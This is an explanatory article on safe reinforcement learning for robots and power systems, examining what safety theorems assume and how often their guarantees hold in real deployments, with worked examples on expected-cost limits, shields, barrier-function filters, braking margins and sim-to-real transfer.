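# How often provable safety guarantees in reinforcement learning hold in real deployments

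## Reinforcement learning, safety constraints and the form of a guarantee

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. Engineers use it for control tasks that are hard to program by hand, such as making a robot walk, steadying the voltage on a power grid or steering a car through traffic. Nothing in the basic method keeps the program within safety limits during or after training.

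Research on safe reinforcement learning tries to supply such limits and has produced many theorems. Under a typical theorem, a learning controller will keep some measure of harm below a threshold if certain conditions hold. These conditions concern the physics of the machine, the behaviour of its surroundings, the data and the software. How often the guarantees hold in real deployments depends largely on whether the conditions are met, which is easier to judge with an understanding of the underlying mathematics.

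### A robot among people

In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a controller in simulation to steer a small wheeled robot through a crowd without hitting anyone, then ran it on a real robot outdoors. The simulated arena measured 12 metres by 12 metres and held 20 pedestrians. The robot had a radius of 20 centimetres and a top speed of one metre per second.

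Researchers describe a task like this as a Markov decision process, a model in which time advances in steps and each step depends only on the one before. The state is the situation at one time step, which here includes the positions of the people and the robot, the robot's motion, and forecasts of where each person is heading. The action is a pair of speeds, one for each horizontal direction. The dynamics are the law, exact or probabilistic, that gives the next state from the current state and action. An engineer can write down part of this law fairly well, such as how the wheels respond to a command, but nobody can write down how every pedestrian will move next. A policy is the rule the robot uses to choose an action from what it observes, and here it is a neural network.

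The reward is a number the robot receives after each step. *Learning Social Navigation from Internet Videos in the Policy State Space* (2026), which trains a similar robot, gives typical figures. The robot earns 5 points for coming within 0.3 metres of the goal. It loses 5 points if it hits a pedestrian or runs onto impassable ground, and the attempt ends. At every other step it gains half a point per metre of progress and loses 0.01 for the time spent, with small extra penalties for reversing and jerky turns. Each attempt is called an episode and here lasts at most 180 steps, or 18 seconds.

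A discount factor γ, set just below 1, reduces the weight of distant rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. With γ = 0.99, the value in that robot's training, a collision 100 steps away counts for about 1.8 points instead of 5. Because the dynamics are unknown, the learner cannot calculate the expected total from a formula and estimates it from rollouts instead. A rollout is one trial run of a policy, in simulation or on hardware, from which the learner records the reward and anything else worth measuring.

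These figures also show why a penalty for collisions is a weak form of safety. Suppose going through a gap between two pedestrians would save the robot 50 steps, worth half a point in time penalties. A collision would turn a gain of 5 into a loss of 5, a swing of 10 points. Leaving aside discounting and the reward for progress, taking the gap increases the expected reward whenever the chance of a collision is below 5%. Discounting raises this threshold. The 5% figure follows from the point values, and nobody chose it as an acceptable risk.

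### Separating cost from reward

The usual remedy is to give each step a cost as well as a reward, where the cost measures only harm or danger. Yao and colleagues draw zones around each pedestrian and around the places the pedestrian may be next, and set the cost by how deeply the robot intrudes into those zones. They preferred this to counting collisions because collisions are rare, and the network learns little from a signal that is nearly always zero.

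With two accounts the task becomes a constrained Markov decision process. In the form that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use, the problem is to find the policy π that solves

maximise E[ Σ γᵗ r(t) ]  subject to  E[ Σ γᵗ c(t) ] ≤ d

where r(t) and c(t) are the reward and cost at step t, the sums run over the whole episode, and d is the limit that the designer sets. A task may have several costs, each with its own limit. The letter E stands for the expectation: the average over starting positions, over any randomness in the policy, and over everything the pedestrians might do.

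A limit on that average can permit more collisions than it appears to. Let the cost be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, and let d be 0.01. Without discounting, the constraint permits an average of one collision per hundred episodes, in any episode. With γ = 0.99 it permits more, since a collision at step 100 adds only about 0.37 to the sum. A policy whose collisions all came that late could have them in 2.7% of episodes and still meet the limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes the safety this formulation offers as only statistical. Stricter versions exist. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common ways to write the constraint. The expected total is among the most popular, partly because it has the same mathematical form as the reward and so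 suits the same algorithms.

### Two places to put the safety

Designers can build in safety by constraining the policy during training. One common technique subtracts a weighted cost from the reward, raising the weight when the average cost of recent episodes exceeds the limit and lowering it when the average falls below it. Yao and colleagues train their robot this way. Achiam and colleagues instead constrain each update. After every batch of rollouts, their algorithm searches for a better policy only among those that are close to the current one and have an estimated cost within the limit. They proved a bound on how far a single update can overshoot the limit, but the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so it can be very loose. They also derived a more cautious update that provably respects the limit, but its steps would be too small for practical use, so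 the algorithm they recommend only approximates it. With all of these methods, the constraint applies only during training, and the deployed network runs with no check on its individual actions.

The alternative is to enforce safety at run time, with a component between the policy and the motors. *Safety with Agency* (2025) defines a safety filter as a supervisor that continuously monitors an autonomous system and adjusts its planned actions when they could lead to catastrophic failure. If a robot's policy proposes moving at full speed, the filter uses a model to work out where the robot and nearby pedestrians could be over the next moments, and substitutes braking or a sidestep if they could collide. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts the interventions into three types: replacing an unsafe action with a safe one, moving it to the nearest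 safe one, or letting the policy choose only from safe actions. Many filters use control barrier functions, which limit how fast the system may approach the edge of a safe set. A shield is a filter that engineers build using formal verification. In principle, the policy itself doesn't have to be safe, because the filter can override it. But the filter has to finish its calculation before the next command is due. According to *Physical AI* (2026), it also needs up-to-date estimates of the state with justified error bounds, a corrective action that the machine can carry out, and a fallback in case the calculation fails.

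### If, then, with probability

Both approaches come with theorems, and nearly all of the theorems have the same skeleton:

If A₁, A₂, …, Aₙ all hold, then P holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

P is the safety property, such as "the expected cost never exceeds d during training". The number δ is the permitted chance of failure. The A's are the assumptions, which may be scattered across a paper's theorem statement, problem definition and footnotes.

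A recent example from the California Institute of Technology shows the pieces. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an algorithm that adjusts a policy's parameters in small steps. At each step it follows the gradient, the direction in which small changes to the parameters improve performance fastest, as closely as it can while keeping the safety cost under control. Their theorem assumes the following:

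- The gradient of the safety cost changes no faster than a known rate.
- The steps are shorter than a threshold that depends on that rate.
- Every step has at least one direction that satisfies the safety condition.
- The estimates from rollouts are bounded in size, and their systematic error, or bias, stays below a fixed amount.
- The number of rollouts per step exceeds a stated formula.

If all these assumptions hold and the first policy is safe, then over K steps the expected safety cost never exceeds its limit by more than a margin, with probability at least 1 − Kδ̄, where δ̄ is the chance of failure allowed for each step. The margin shrinks as the bias falls and the number of rollouts grows. If δ̄ is 1 in 10,000, the probability is at least 90% over 1,000 steps, but over 10,000 steps the lower bound is zero, so there is no guarantee. The designer can avoid this by choosing a smaller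 δ̄, which requires more rollouts.

The probability in this theorem concerns randomness in training. At 90%, up to one training run in ten may fail to achieve property P because of unlucky rollouts. P concerns an average, so even a successful run can produce a policy that occasionally causes harm. For a run-time filter, δ can be zero. Krasowski and colleagues prove by induction that a system which starts in a verified state and takes only verified actions stays safe until the episode ends, because each verified action leads only to states where another is available. This guarantee depends on the model against which the states and actions are verified.

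A correct proof shows that P holds if the A's hold, but it doesn't show that the A's hold. Suppose a theorem shows that the robot will never drive into anyone, provided nobody in the square moves faster than 1.5 metres per second. If a jogger comes through at three metres per second, the proof is still correct but the guarantee no longer applies, and the robot may or may not hit the jogger.

Tests by Yao and colleagues illustrate how a departure from the training conditions can raise or lower the risk of collision. They measured collision rates rather than proving a guarantee, but they changed one feature of the crowd at a time, much as a false assumption would. Under the training conditions, their best version hit someone in 2.93% of episodes. The rate rose to 12.75% when a fifth of the pedestrians could move at up to two metres per second, and fell to 1.04% when the pedestrians followed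 a different mathematical model of walking.

A nearly true assumption does not make a theorem's conclusion nearly true unless the theorem includes a term for the error. Mestres and colleagues include such a term for bias in the estimates. Earlier versions of their theorem required unbiased estimates, a condition that the most widely used training algorithms do not meet. The new version accepts bias and adds it to the margin. This is an improvement, but someone now has to find the size of the bias, and the team has no tight figure for it in its own experiments.

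Mestres and colleagues state that their runs in these experiments did not meet the proof's requirements for the number of rollouts or the step size. The resulting policies nonetheless worked on a humanoid robot and on a small drone, which avoided moving obstacles and stayed inside its arena. The team describes the theoretical guarantees as loose compared with the safety achieved. The theorem can therefore be sound without explaining why the drone flew safely. The successful flights are experimental evidence about the drone that does not depend on the proof.

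An audit of a guarantee therefore has to check each of its assumptions, and much of this literature relies on four of them. Known dynamics means that the designer's model covers everything relevant to safety that the machine and its surroundings can do next. Krasowski and colleagues regard provably safe methods as inapplicable without such a model. Ergodicity means that the system can get back to any state from any other, so no mistake is permanent. Wachi and colleagues point out that this is untrue of many practical applications, where a machine cannot recover by itself from a catastrophic action. Decay with distance means that in a network of many agents, such as the controllers on a power grid, one agent's influence on another shrinks exponentially with the distance between them. Exact gradients means that the analysis treats the gradients, and the expected rewards and costs, as free of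 estimation error, although a learner that does not know the dynamics has to estimate them from a finite number of rollouts.

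## What the theorem promises and what would count as keeping it

In theorems about safe reinforcement learning, "safe" can refer to guarantees of very different strength. The weakest common guarantee is that the expected cost stays below a limit. A stronger one is that, with high probability, a whole episode will pass without a safety violation. The strongest is that no violation will ever happen. A guarantee may also apply only during learning, only after deployment, or throughout.

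### From an average to never

With a cost of 1 per collision and no discounting, an expected-cost limit of 0.1 permits an average of one collision every ten episodes. If each trip is an episode, a delivery robot that makes 50 trips a day could hit an average of five people a day and stay within the limit.

A guarantee about whole episodes limits the probability that an episode contains any violation. Wachi and colleagues show that this probability is at most the expected number of unsafe steps per episode, because every episode with a violation has at least one such step. Some researchers therefore control the probability indirectly by limiting the expected number, which is easier to optimize. The same bound applies to an expected cost only if every violation has a cost of at least 1. If the cost measures how far a robot intrudes on someone's space, an expected cost of 0.1 could mean a slight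 intrusion in every episode.

"Never" means with probability one. Wachi and colleagues distinguish a limit on the total cost of every episode from a limit on the cost of every step. A limit on the total still allows some high-cost steps in each episode, so it suits battery wear better than collisions.

| Promise | What it still permits | Period it usually covers | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
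| Expected cost of at most 0.1, with 1 per collision | A collision in one episode in ten | The policies produced during training, and deployment if the policy and the conditions stay the same | An average well above 0.1 over many episodes |
| No violation in an episode, with 99% probability | Violations in one episode in a hundred, however serious | Whichever phase and length of time the theorem names | Violations in clearly more than 1% of episodes |
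| No violation ever | Nothing | Training and deployment for a run-time filter; deployment alone for a policy that engineers verify after training | A single violation |

The period a guarantee covers depends mostly on the method. A learner that is taught safety through penalties can behave unsafely early in training. Krasowski and colleagues note that such learners usually settle on a safer policy, but without a formal guarantee. They reserve the term "provably safe" for methods with hard guarantees during both training and operation.

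### How small risks add up

A policy can stay within a risk limit at every step and still exceed that limit over an episode. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a four-step task. Each step offers a harmless action and a risky one that leads to disaster with probability 0.1, and the specification allows a total probability of disaster of at most 0.1. The probabilistic shield described in the paper permits an action if the system could still meet the limit by behaving as safely as possible from then on. The risky action passes this test every time, because the harmless one is always available later. A policy that takes the risk at all four steps ends in disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. A shield that tracked past risks would prevent this, but it would be harder to compute and block more actions.

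Any event with a fixed small chance at each step will almost certainly happen eventually. Designers of probabilistic shields therefore often limit the promise to a set number of steps, such as the length of a mission or the life of a battery. A stricter promise can still reduce performance. In a simulated delivery task in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone had to avoid buildings while gusts sometimes pushed it off course. It learned to fly between the buildings when the permitted risk was 3% or 5% over 20 steps, but when the permitted risk was zero, it flew all the way around them and earned a lower reward.

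Risk also accumulates with retraining, so a bound such as the 1 − Kδ of Mestres and colleagues falls to zero after enough updates. Even then, failure is not certain. If each of 1,000 updates independently had a 0.001 probability of failure, the chance of no failures would be about 37%. The bound would be zero because it does not assume independence.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, limit the total probability of error by shrinking the allowance for each successive test. Their method trains each new policy in simulation. Before the new policy acts in the real environment, the method estimates its cost from data the current, safe policy has already recorded there. In the simplest version, successive tests receive a half, a sixth, a twelfth and so on of a lifetime error budget, and these shares add up to the whole budget. With a budget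 of 5%, the first test may wrongly approve an unsafe policy with probability 2.5%, and the hundredth with probability 0.0005%. Stricter tests need more data, so the full method passes a successful test's allowance on to the next test.

Under the method's assumptions, every policy ever deployed is safe with probability at least 95%, no matter how inaccurate the simulator is. "Safe" here still means only that the expected cost is within its limit.

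### Why testing alone is not enough

Testing a system instead of proving it safe takes too long when failures are rare. Suppose a machine fails with probability p in each hour, independently of other hours. The chance of n hours without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free hours to bring this chance down to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the rule of three, n ≈ 3/p for small p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

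For a rate of one failure per million hours, the rule requires about three million failure-free hours. That is more than 340 years for one machine, or about four months for 1,000 machines running day and night. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. A substantial change to the policy restarts the count, because the earlier hours tested a different policy.

Experiments on learning robots are far shorter. *SEVI* (2026) describes a hardware trial on a USB insertion task, with three three-hour training sessions for each method. The new method had 57.1% fewer unsafe events than SQRL. Nine hours can be enough to compare methods when unsafe events are common, but nine hours without one would show only that they happen less often than about once every three hours.

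A weak guarantee takes far fewer trials to test than a strong one. For example, 29 episodes in a row without a collision are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below one in ten. A proof is therefore most useful for guarantees about rare events, and during training, when the test itself could cause the harm.

A proof can cover every situation in its model, however rare, but its assumptions may be as hard to test as its conclusion. Suppose a theorem about a drone assumes that gusts never exceed a certain strength. If stronger gusts come once in a million hours, waiting to see whether one arrives takes as long as waiting for a crash. The proof saves effort only when engineers have a better way to check the assumption. For instance, they might measure the wind continuously and find that the strongest gusts stay far below the limit, whereas a record of zero crashes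 would not show how close the drone had come to crashing.

### Four outcomes for a deployed system

To judge a guarantee in use, an auditor has to compare the theorem with both the deployed system and its safety record. There are four possible outcomes:

- Kept as proved: engineers checked the assumptions on the deployed system, and the promise held.
- Kept without the proof: the promise held, but an assumption was false or nobody had checked it.
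- Not applicable: the theorem concerns a different algorithm, machine or property from the one deployed.
- Broken: the system violated the promise.

The drone flights and humanoid walks by Mestres and colleagues belong under "kept without the proof", because the runs did not meet the theorem's requirements for rollouts and step size. Constrained policy optimization may belong under "not applicable", because its recommended algorithm only approximates the update that has the guarantee.

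Engineers can check some assumptions more easily than others. Tangri and Calliess's method weights data from the old policy to produce an estimate for the new one, and it assumes a known cap on those weights. If the cap is too low, the estimate can make the new policy look safer than it is. The capped weights average one when the assumption holds and less than one when it fails, so users can look for signs of failure in the recorded data. Other assumptions concern things outside the model. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system out of any state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly.

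Deciding whether a guarantee has been broken can also take care. A single violation refutes a guarantee that something never happens, and if the proof is correct, at least one of its assumptions must have been false. A limit on an average takes more evidence to refute. If each episode has a 10% chance of ending in a collision, a run of 20 episodes will contain three or more collisions about 32% of the time, so three would be weak evidence that the system exceeds a limit of 0.1. Six or more would occur only about 1% of the time. When the theorem holds only with probability 1 − δ, a policy that exceeds the limit may come from one of the unlucky training runs that the theorem allows.

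Whether a guarantee held also depends on what counts as a violation. Krasowski and colleagues observe that in practice designers often weaken the specification to "legal" or "passive" safety, which leaves out unavoidable violations caused by others. If another driver hits a car from behind, the collision may count as an accident in the statistics without violating the guarantee.

### What the surveys count

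Krasowski and colleagues come closest to a full count of methods with hard guarantees. They searched two databases and found 620 papers, then kept 160 after screening titles and abstracts. A closer reading left 47 whose methods they regard as provably safe during both training and operation. This count is generous because they include some methods whose original papers allow disturbances of any size, reasoning that these methods would be provably safe if the disturbances were bounded.

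Their table of applications marks physical experiments for six of the 47 papers, or about one in eight. Two involve aerial vehicles, two autonomous driving and two robot arms. One of the driving experiments used an F1TENTH car, a small-scale racing vehicle. The papers date from 2014 to 2023, so the proportion may have changed since.

The team also ran a benchmark with two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and steadying a simplified drone that could move only in a vertical plane. They tested five learning algorithms, with ten random seeds for each configuration. Learners with a safety component never violated the constraints during training, while those without one did so even after their performance had levelled off. Replacing unsafe actions worked better on average than moving them to the nearest safe action or restricting the policy's choices.

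The absence of safety violations is good evidence that the code implements the theorem correctly. It doesn't test the theorem's assumptions, because the simulator drew the drone's disturbances from the same bounded set that the team had used to calculate which states were safe, so no gust could exceed the limit. Krasowski and colleagues think the results are likely to carry over to real systems, since engineers often represent a complicated machine by a simple model plus a disturbance term and can check that model against recorded behaviour. This is reasonable, but the check covers only the behaviour that was recorded. Even in simulation, small numerical errors could leave the program without a solution when it searched for the nearest safe action, so it needed a fallback.

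*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) labels the constraints in each study as hard or soft. A method for hard constraints is supposed to enforce them strictly, for example by replacing unsafe actions, while a method for soft constraints only encourages the learner to respect them. A tally of the review's tables gives 84 studies, of which 40 have hard constraints, 43 have soft ones and one has both. Hard constraints appear in 12 of 17 studies of voltage control, but only six of 14 on energy management in buildings.

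These labels describe what a method should achieve in theory. Su and colleagues warn that deployed systems may still violate hard constraints, because the algorithms have shortcomings, simulations differ from real grids, and renewable output and demand are uncertain. The labels are also somewhat loose. One stability study counts as hard even though it uses a barrier function, and the review generally treats barrier-function methods as soft.

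The review's short list of real deployments covers reinforcement learning of every kind, including uses in gas turbines, coal-fired power plants, and cooling and ventilation in buildings and data centres. The review identifies explicit use of safe reinforcement learning in only one case, DeepThermal, which adjusts combustion at four coal-fired plants in China. DeepThermal handles its constraints with a weighted penalty, which is a soft method. In experiments lasting 1 to 1.5 hours, it raised combustion efficiency by up to 0.52%, but the review gives no rate of constraint violations. Su and colleagues do not distinguish ordinary from safe reinforcement learning in this list because they reason that any method in practical use must avoid violations, but it would take a count of violations to establish that deployed methods do avoid them.

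There appears to be no published count of how often deployed systems meet the assumptions of their theorems, or how often the promises hold when they do. Neither survey counts the papers that tested their assumptions on real equipment. The figures from Krasowski and colleagues allow an upper bound on published demonstrations. A paper cannot show that a promise held on a physical machine unless it describes an experiment on one, so at most six of the 47 could qualify as "kept as proved" on their own evidence. The number is lower if any of the six left its assumptions unchecked. The bound is a poor guide to success in later use, since engineers may have deployed methods that had been tested only in simulation when they were published.

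Operators of an individual system can use logs of disturbances, measurement errors and computing times to check how often each assumption held. The rule of three applies to assumptions as well as to accidents. If a drone flies for 1,000 representative hours without meeting a gust above the modelled limit, its operators can conclude with 95% confidence that such gusts occur less often than about once every 330 hours.

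## Checking the assumption of known dynamics

A run-time filter checks an action by predicting its result, so its guarantee depends on how accurately it models the dynamics. If the brakes are weaker or the wind is stronger than in the model, the filter can allow an action that leads to a crash.

### How engineers compute a shield

Engineers compute a shield before the system runs. They start from a model with a finite number of states and a list of the states that count as failures. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* works through the case of a drone on a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. Wind from the southwest can turn a move north into a move northeast. For an absolute guarantee, the calculation ignores how likely this is and treats the wind as an opponent that picks the worst outcome after the drone has chosen its move. It then works backwards from the failures:

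1. Mark every cell that contains a building as dangerous.
2. Add every cell from which each available move could, with the wrong wind, end in a dangerous cell.
3. Repeat step 2 with the enlarged set until it adds no more cells.
4. For each remaining cell, record the moves that cannot end in a dangerous cell whatever the wind does.

Every remaining cell has at least one such move, since otherwise step 2 would have added it to the dangerous set. The recorded moves lead only to other remaining cells, so a drone that starts in one of them and follows the recorded moves never hits a building. Computing time grows in proportion to the size of the model, and the best current methods can handle billions of states.

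The wind in the model can produce any outcome on the list but no others. If a real gust can carry the drone two cells, a cell that passed the search may be dangerous. Engineers also shrink the model by leaving out features they consider irrelevant to safety, such as temperature in the drone example. Leaving out temperature would be a mistake for a vehicle whose brakes weaken as they heat up. If the drone ends up in a dangerous cell anyway, it needs a fallback, such as landing, but the guarantee no longer covers the drone.

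### How a barrier function filter chooses an action

Control barrier functions suit systems whose positions and speeds vary continuously. The function h gives each state x a number, which is zero or more when the state is safe. Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel (2025), in *Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays*, give the condition for a controller that acts in steps:

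h(xₖ₊₁) ≥ q · h(xₖ), where q is a fixed number between 0 and 1

If the system starts in a safe state, h(x₀) is at least zero. After one step h is at least q · h(x₀), and after k steps it is at least qᵏ · h(x₀). This lower bound can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative, so the system stays in the safe set.

At each step the policy proposes an action, and the filter uses its model to compute which actions would satisfy the condition. It then picks the one closest to the proposal, which is the proposal itself if that satisfies the condition. For linear dynamics with simple limits on position and speed, finding the closest action is a constrained least-squares problem that standard software can solve.

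Suppose a cart is moving at speed v towards a wall a distance d away. If its brakes can slow it by b metres per second every second, it needs v²/2b metres to stop. A suitable barrier function is therefore h = d − v²/2b, the distance that would be left after an emergency stop. At 10 m/s and 20 metres from the wall, with b = 4 m/s², h is 20 − 12.5 = 7.5 metres. If the filter acts every 0.1 seconds with q = 0.9, the next value of h must be at least 0.9 × 7.5 = 6.75. If the policy proposes coasting, which would move the cart one metre and reduce h to 6.5, the filter substitutes the gentlest braking that satisfies the condition, about 1 m/s². With q close to zero, the filter would let the cart coast until almost the last moment.

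The proof needs a barrier function for which every safe state has an acceptable action within the limits of the motors and brakes. Distance to the wall would not work, because a cart one metre from the wall at 10 m/s is still at a positive distance but cannot avoid a collision. The proof also covers only the moments at which the controller acts, and Paredes Salazar and colleagues point out that a system can violate a constraint between them.

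### A cart with weaker brakes than its model

With an assumed braking strength of 4 m/s², the theorem certifies a cart at 10 m/s as safe down to 12.5 metres from the wall. At that point h is zero and only full braking is acceptable. If the real brakes provide only 3.2 m/s² and commands reach them 0.1 seconds late, the cart travels one metre before it begins to slow and another 15.6 metres before it stops, so it needs 16.6 metres. If the filter starts braking at 12.5 metres, the cart hits the wall at about 5.1 m/s.

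Full braking keeps h constant in the model, but with the real brakes h still falls by 0.2 metres for every metre travelled. Once h reaches zero, no available action satisfies the barrier condition.

The proof holds again if the filter uses a worst-case margin. If engineers establish that braking is never weaker than 3 m/s² and the delay is never longer than 0.15 seconds, the filter reserves v²/6 + 0.15v metres, which is enough for any cart within those bounds. The table compares this filter with three others, assuming each checks the cart continuously and brakes fully at the last permitted moment.

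| Model in the filter | Distance reserved at 10 m/s | Result for the real cart | Top speed allowed 12.5 m from the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking of 4 m/s², no delay | 12.5 m | Hits the wall at 5.1 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Braking of 3.2 m/s², delay of 0.1 s (exact) | 16.6 m | Stops at the wall | 8.6 m/s |
| Braking of at least 3 m/s², delay of at most 0.15 s | 18.2 m | Stops 1.5 m short | 8.2 m/s |
| Braking of at least 1 m/s², delay of at most 0.15 s | 51.5 m | Stops 35 m short | 4.9 m/s |

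The modest margin makes the cart about 5% slower near the wall than exact knowledge would allow. A bound of 1 m/s², which might cover an icy floor, makes it 44% slower, even if ice never forms.

A filter that predicts several steps ahead can be an alternative to a wider margin for handling delays. Paredes Salazar and colleagues simulated such a filter on an object much like the cart, with commands arriving one step late and the controller given no information about the delay. The filter made its predictions assuming a constant command. When the target was within the permitted range, the object stayed within its limits as long as the prediction reached further ahead than the delay. The designer therefore doesn't need to know the exact delay, but has to assume that it is shorter than the prediction horizon. Ordinary performance tests may not reveal such a timing error. According to *Safe Embodied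 AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a robot transferred from simulation can go on completing its task while its safety interventions come too late on the real hardware.

### What "perfect" means for a safety filter

Safety margins reduce performance, but *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not limit what a policy can achieve. If a learning algorithm would converge without the filter, it also converges with it, and the resulting policy earns as much long-run reward as the best policy that never fails. The filter removes only actions that no safe policy could use, and the learner can treat the filtered world as an ordinary Markov decision process. The theorem assumes that training starts in a safe state, that the dynamics do not change over time, and that the same filter stays in place after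 training. Because of the last assumption, it would not cover the humanoid robot that Ames (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained with a barrier filter and then ran without one.

A perfect filter replaces every action that could take the system out of the largest set of states in which it can stay safe forever, and leaves every other action unchanged. For the real cart, the filter that reserves 12.5 metres fails to replace some unsafe actions. The one that reserves 18.2 metres replaces some safe actions, because it makes the cart brake when it could still stop in time by braking later. The margin therefore restores the proof of safety but loses the proof of optimality. However, a margin reduces performance only when it guards against conditions that cannot occur. If the brakes vary from one stop to the next and are sometimes as weak as 3 m/s², with delays as long as 0.15 seconds, then 18.2 metres is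 exactly right.

Exact filters are impractical for most robots. Oh and colleagues state that the standard numerical method does not scale beyond six continuous state dimensions, while their simulated car had more than 40 observation dimensions. They therefore trained neural networks to approximate a perfect filter and tested two versions. The first used a network to judge whether the current state was safe. Some violations still occurred, but fewer than with two learning methods that had no filter. The second simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and approved the action only if the car could reach a safe state such as a standstill. It had no violations in two tasks with five random seeds each.

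Policies trained with either filter matched or exceeded the rewards of the unfiltered methods. This is encouraging for approximate filters, but like the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, the experiment took place entirely in simulation and did not test a filter with an inaccurate model.

### Assuming a bound on the error

The most common way to handle model error is to assume that it stays below a bound, as the cart's margin does. The proof then doesn't need an exact model, but the bound must hold everywhere the system goes. *Escaping Offline Pessimism* (2026) assumes such a bound on the difference between a simulator and reality, and acknowledges that the usual uncertainty estimates do not automatically provide one. It suggests calibrating them for each task, for instance by measuring the model's errors on held-out data and adding a safety margin.

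Held-back data can be misleading, however, because a trained policy may visit states that the recordings do not cover. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural networks trained to imitate a walking robot's motion. The rebuilt simulators were accurate on held-back recordings. In simulators built from a single network, policies fell in at most 0.2% of 512 episodes, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes in a physics engine. None of the 10,000 recorded data points was a fall, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from. The failed policies had also strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as the original developers' policy did. Reinforcement learning searches for high reward, which can lead it to states where the simulator is wrong in the policy's favour. Engineers should therefore measure model error on the trained policy's own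 trajectories, and measure it again after retraining.

Later errors can exceed the largest error in a sample. In 100 flights in a second simulator, the quadrotor policy in *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) cut up to 97.1 millimetres into the space around obstacles, and the paper suggests enlarging the obstacles during training to compensate. If later flights are like these 100, the sample shows with 95% confidence only that at most about 3% of them will cut in further.

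### Testing several models at run time

Engineers who cannot settle on one model can prepare several and rule out the wrong ones during operation. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) presents a way to do this that preserves the proof of safety. Each candidate model consists of equations for the physical motion, a controller, and a machine-checked proof that the controller is safe if the equations are right.

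Verification-preserving model updates generate candidate models by changing the equations, the controller and the proof together. One update adds a disturbance term to the equations and makes the controller more conservative to compensate. Another replaces an unknown quantity, such as braking strength, with a measured value, and a third turns a stationary obstacle into a moving one. Because each update also changes the proof, engineers don't have to start again for every variation. The theorem prover KeYmaera X checks each new proof.

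At run time, the system permits only actions that are safe under every remaining model. After each step, a monitor checks whether the observed change of state was possible under each model and discards the models that ruled it out. An active version of the algorithm favours safe actions whose results would distinguish between the remaining models.

For the cart, the candidate braking rates might be 4, 3.2 and 2.5 m/s². Ignoring the delay, a cart moving at 10 m/s must at first reserve 20 metres for stopping, which is the distance it needs at the lowest rate. If a hard stop far from the wall shows that the true rate is 3.2 m/s², the reserve falls to 15.6 metres. The cart then regains performance that it would lose under a permanent worst-case margin.

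The safety theorem assumes that at least one of the starting models is accurate. Fulton and Platzer tested the method in a simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which an unknown factor changed the effect of every acceleration command. The factor varied between episodes but stayed constant within each one. Their method had no safety violations in 1,000 training episodes, while an earlier method based on a single model had 204 more crashes. The experiments were designed so that the starting models included the true one, so the results support the theorem but don't show how often engineers would manage to include an accurate model.

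If none of the candidate models is accurate, the monitors may eventually discard them all. The published algorithm makes an action available if every remaining model allows it. With no models left, every action meets that condition, so the filter stops restricting the policy just when the evidence against its models is strongest. A deployed version would need a separate rule for this case, such as stopping the machine.

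Changing conditions cause a similar problem. A cart might discard its wet-brake model on a dry morning and need it when rain starts in the afternoon. In one experiment, Fulton and Platzer restored the full set of models each time a simulated car moved from one subtask to the next. A cart could likewise restore its models whenever the weather changes.

### Adapting from a simulator to reality

A policy trained in a simulator faces the same problem on a larger scale, because the whole simulator is the model. *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes that earlier work could make the transfer safe only if the dynamics relevant to safety stayed the same. *SPiDR* (As, Qu et al., 2025) relaxed this requirement by training in many randomly varied simulators and penalizing the policy for visiting states where the simulators' predictions differ. It instead assumes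 that even the least accurate of these simulators is within a bounded distance of reality.

Research published in 2026 goes further and uses real data to adapt the policy after transfer. One approach is to estimate the real machine's parameters. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) proves that the expected cost after transfer is at most

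d + L · ε(N)

where d is the cost limit in training, L limits how fast the cost can change with the parameters, and ε(N) is the expected error of the estimate given the amount of real data N. With d = 0.1, L = 0.5 and an expected error of 0.1, the guaranteed limit rises to 0.15. The theorem does not require engineers to know the real parameters in advance. It does assume that the policy was already safe in training for every possible set of parameters, including the real one, and that L is finite. To turn the formula into a number, someone also has to find L.

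Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, instead keep a cautious policy in reserve while a new one learns on the real system. Before each action, their algorithm adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking the action and then switching to the cautious policy. If the total is below the limit, the new policy may act. Otherwise, the cautious one takes over. For example, if the limit is 1 and the cost so far is 0.4, the new policy can continue with a forecast of 0.5 but not 0.7. The forecast includes a penalty for uncertainty about the dynamics, and this penalty shrinks as the algorithm collects real data.

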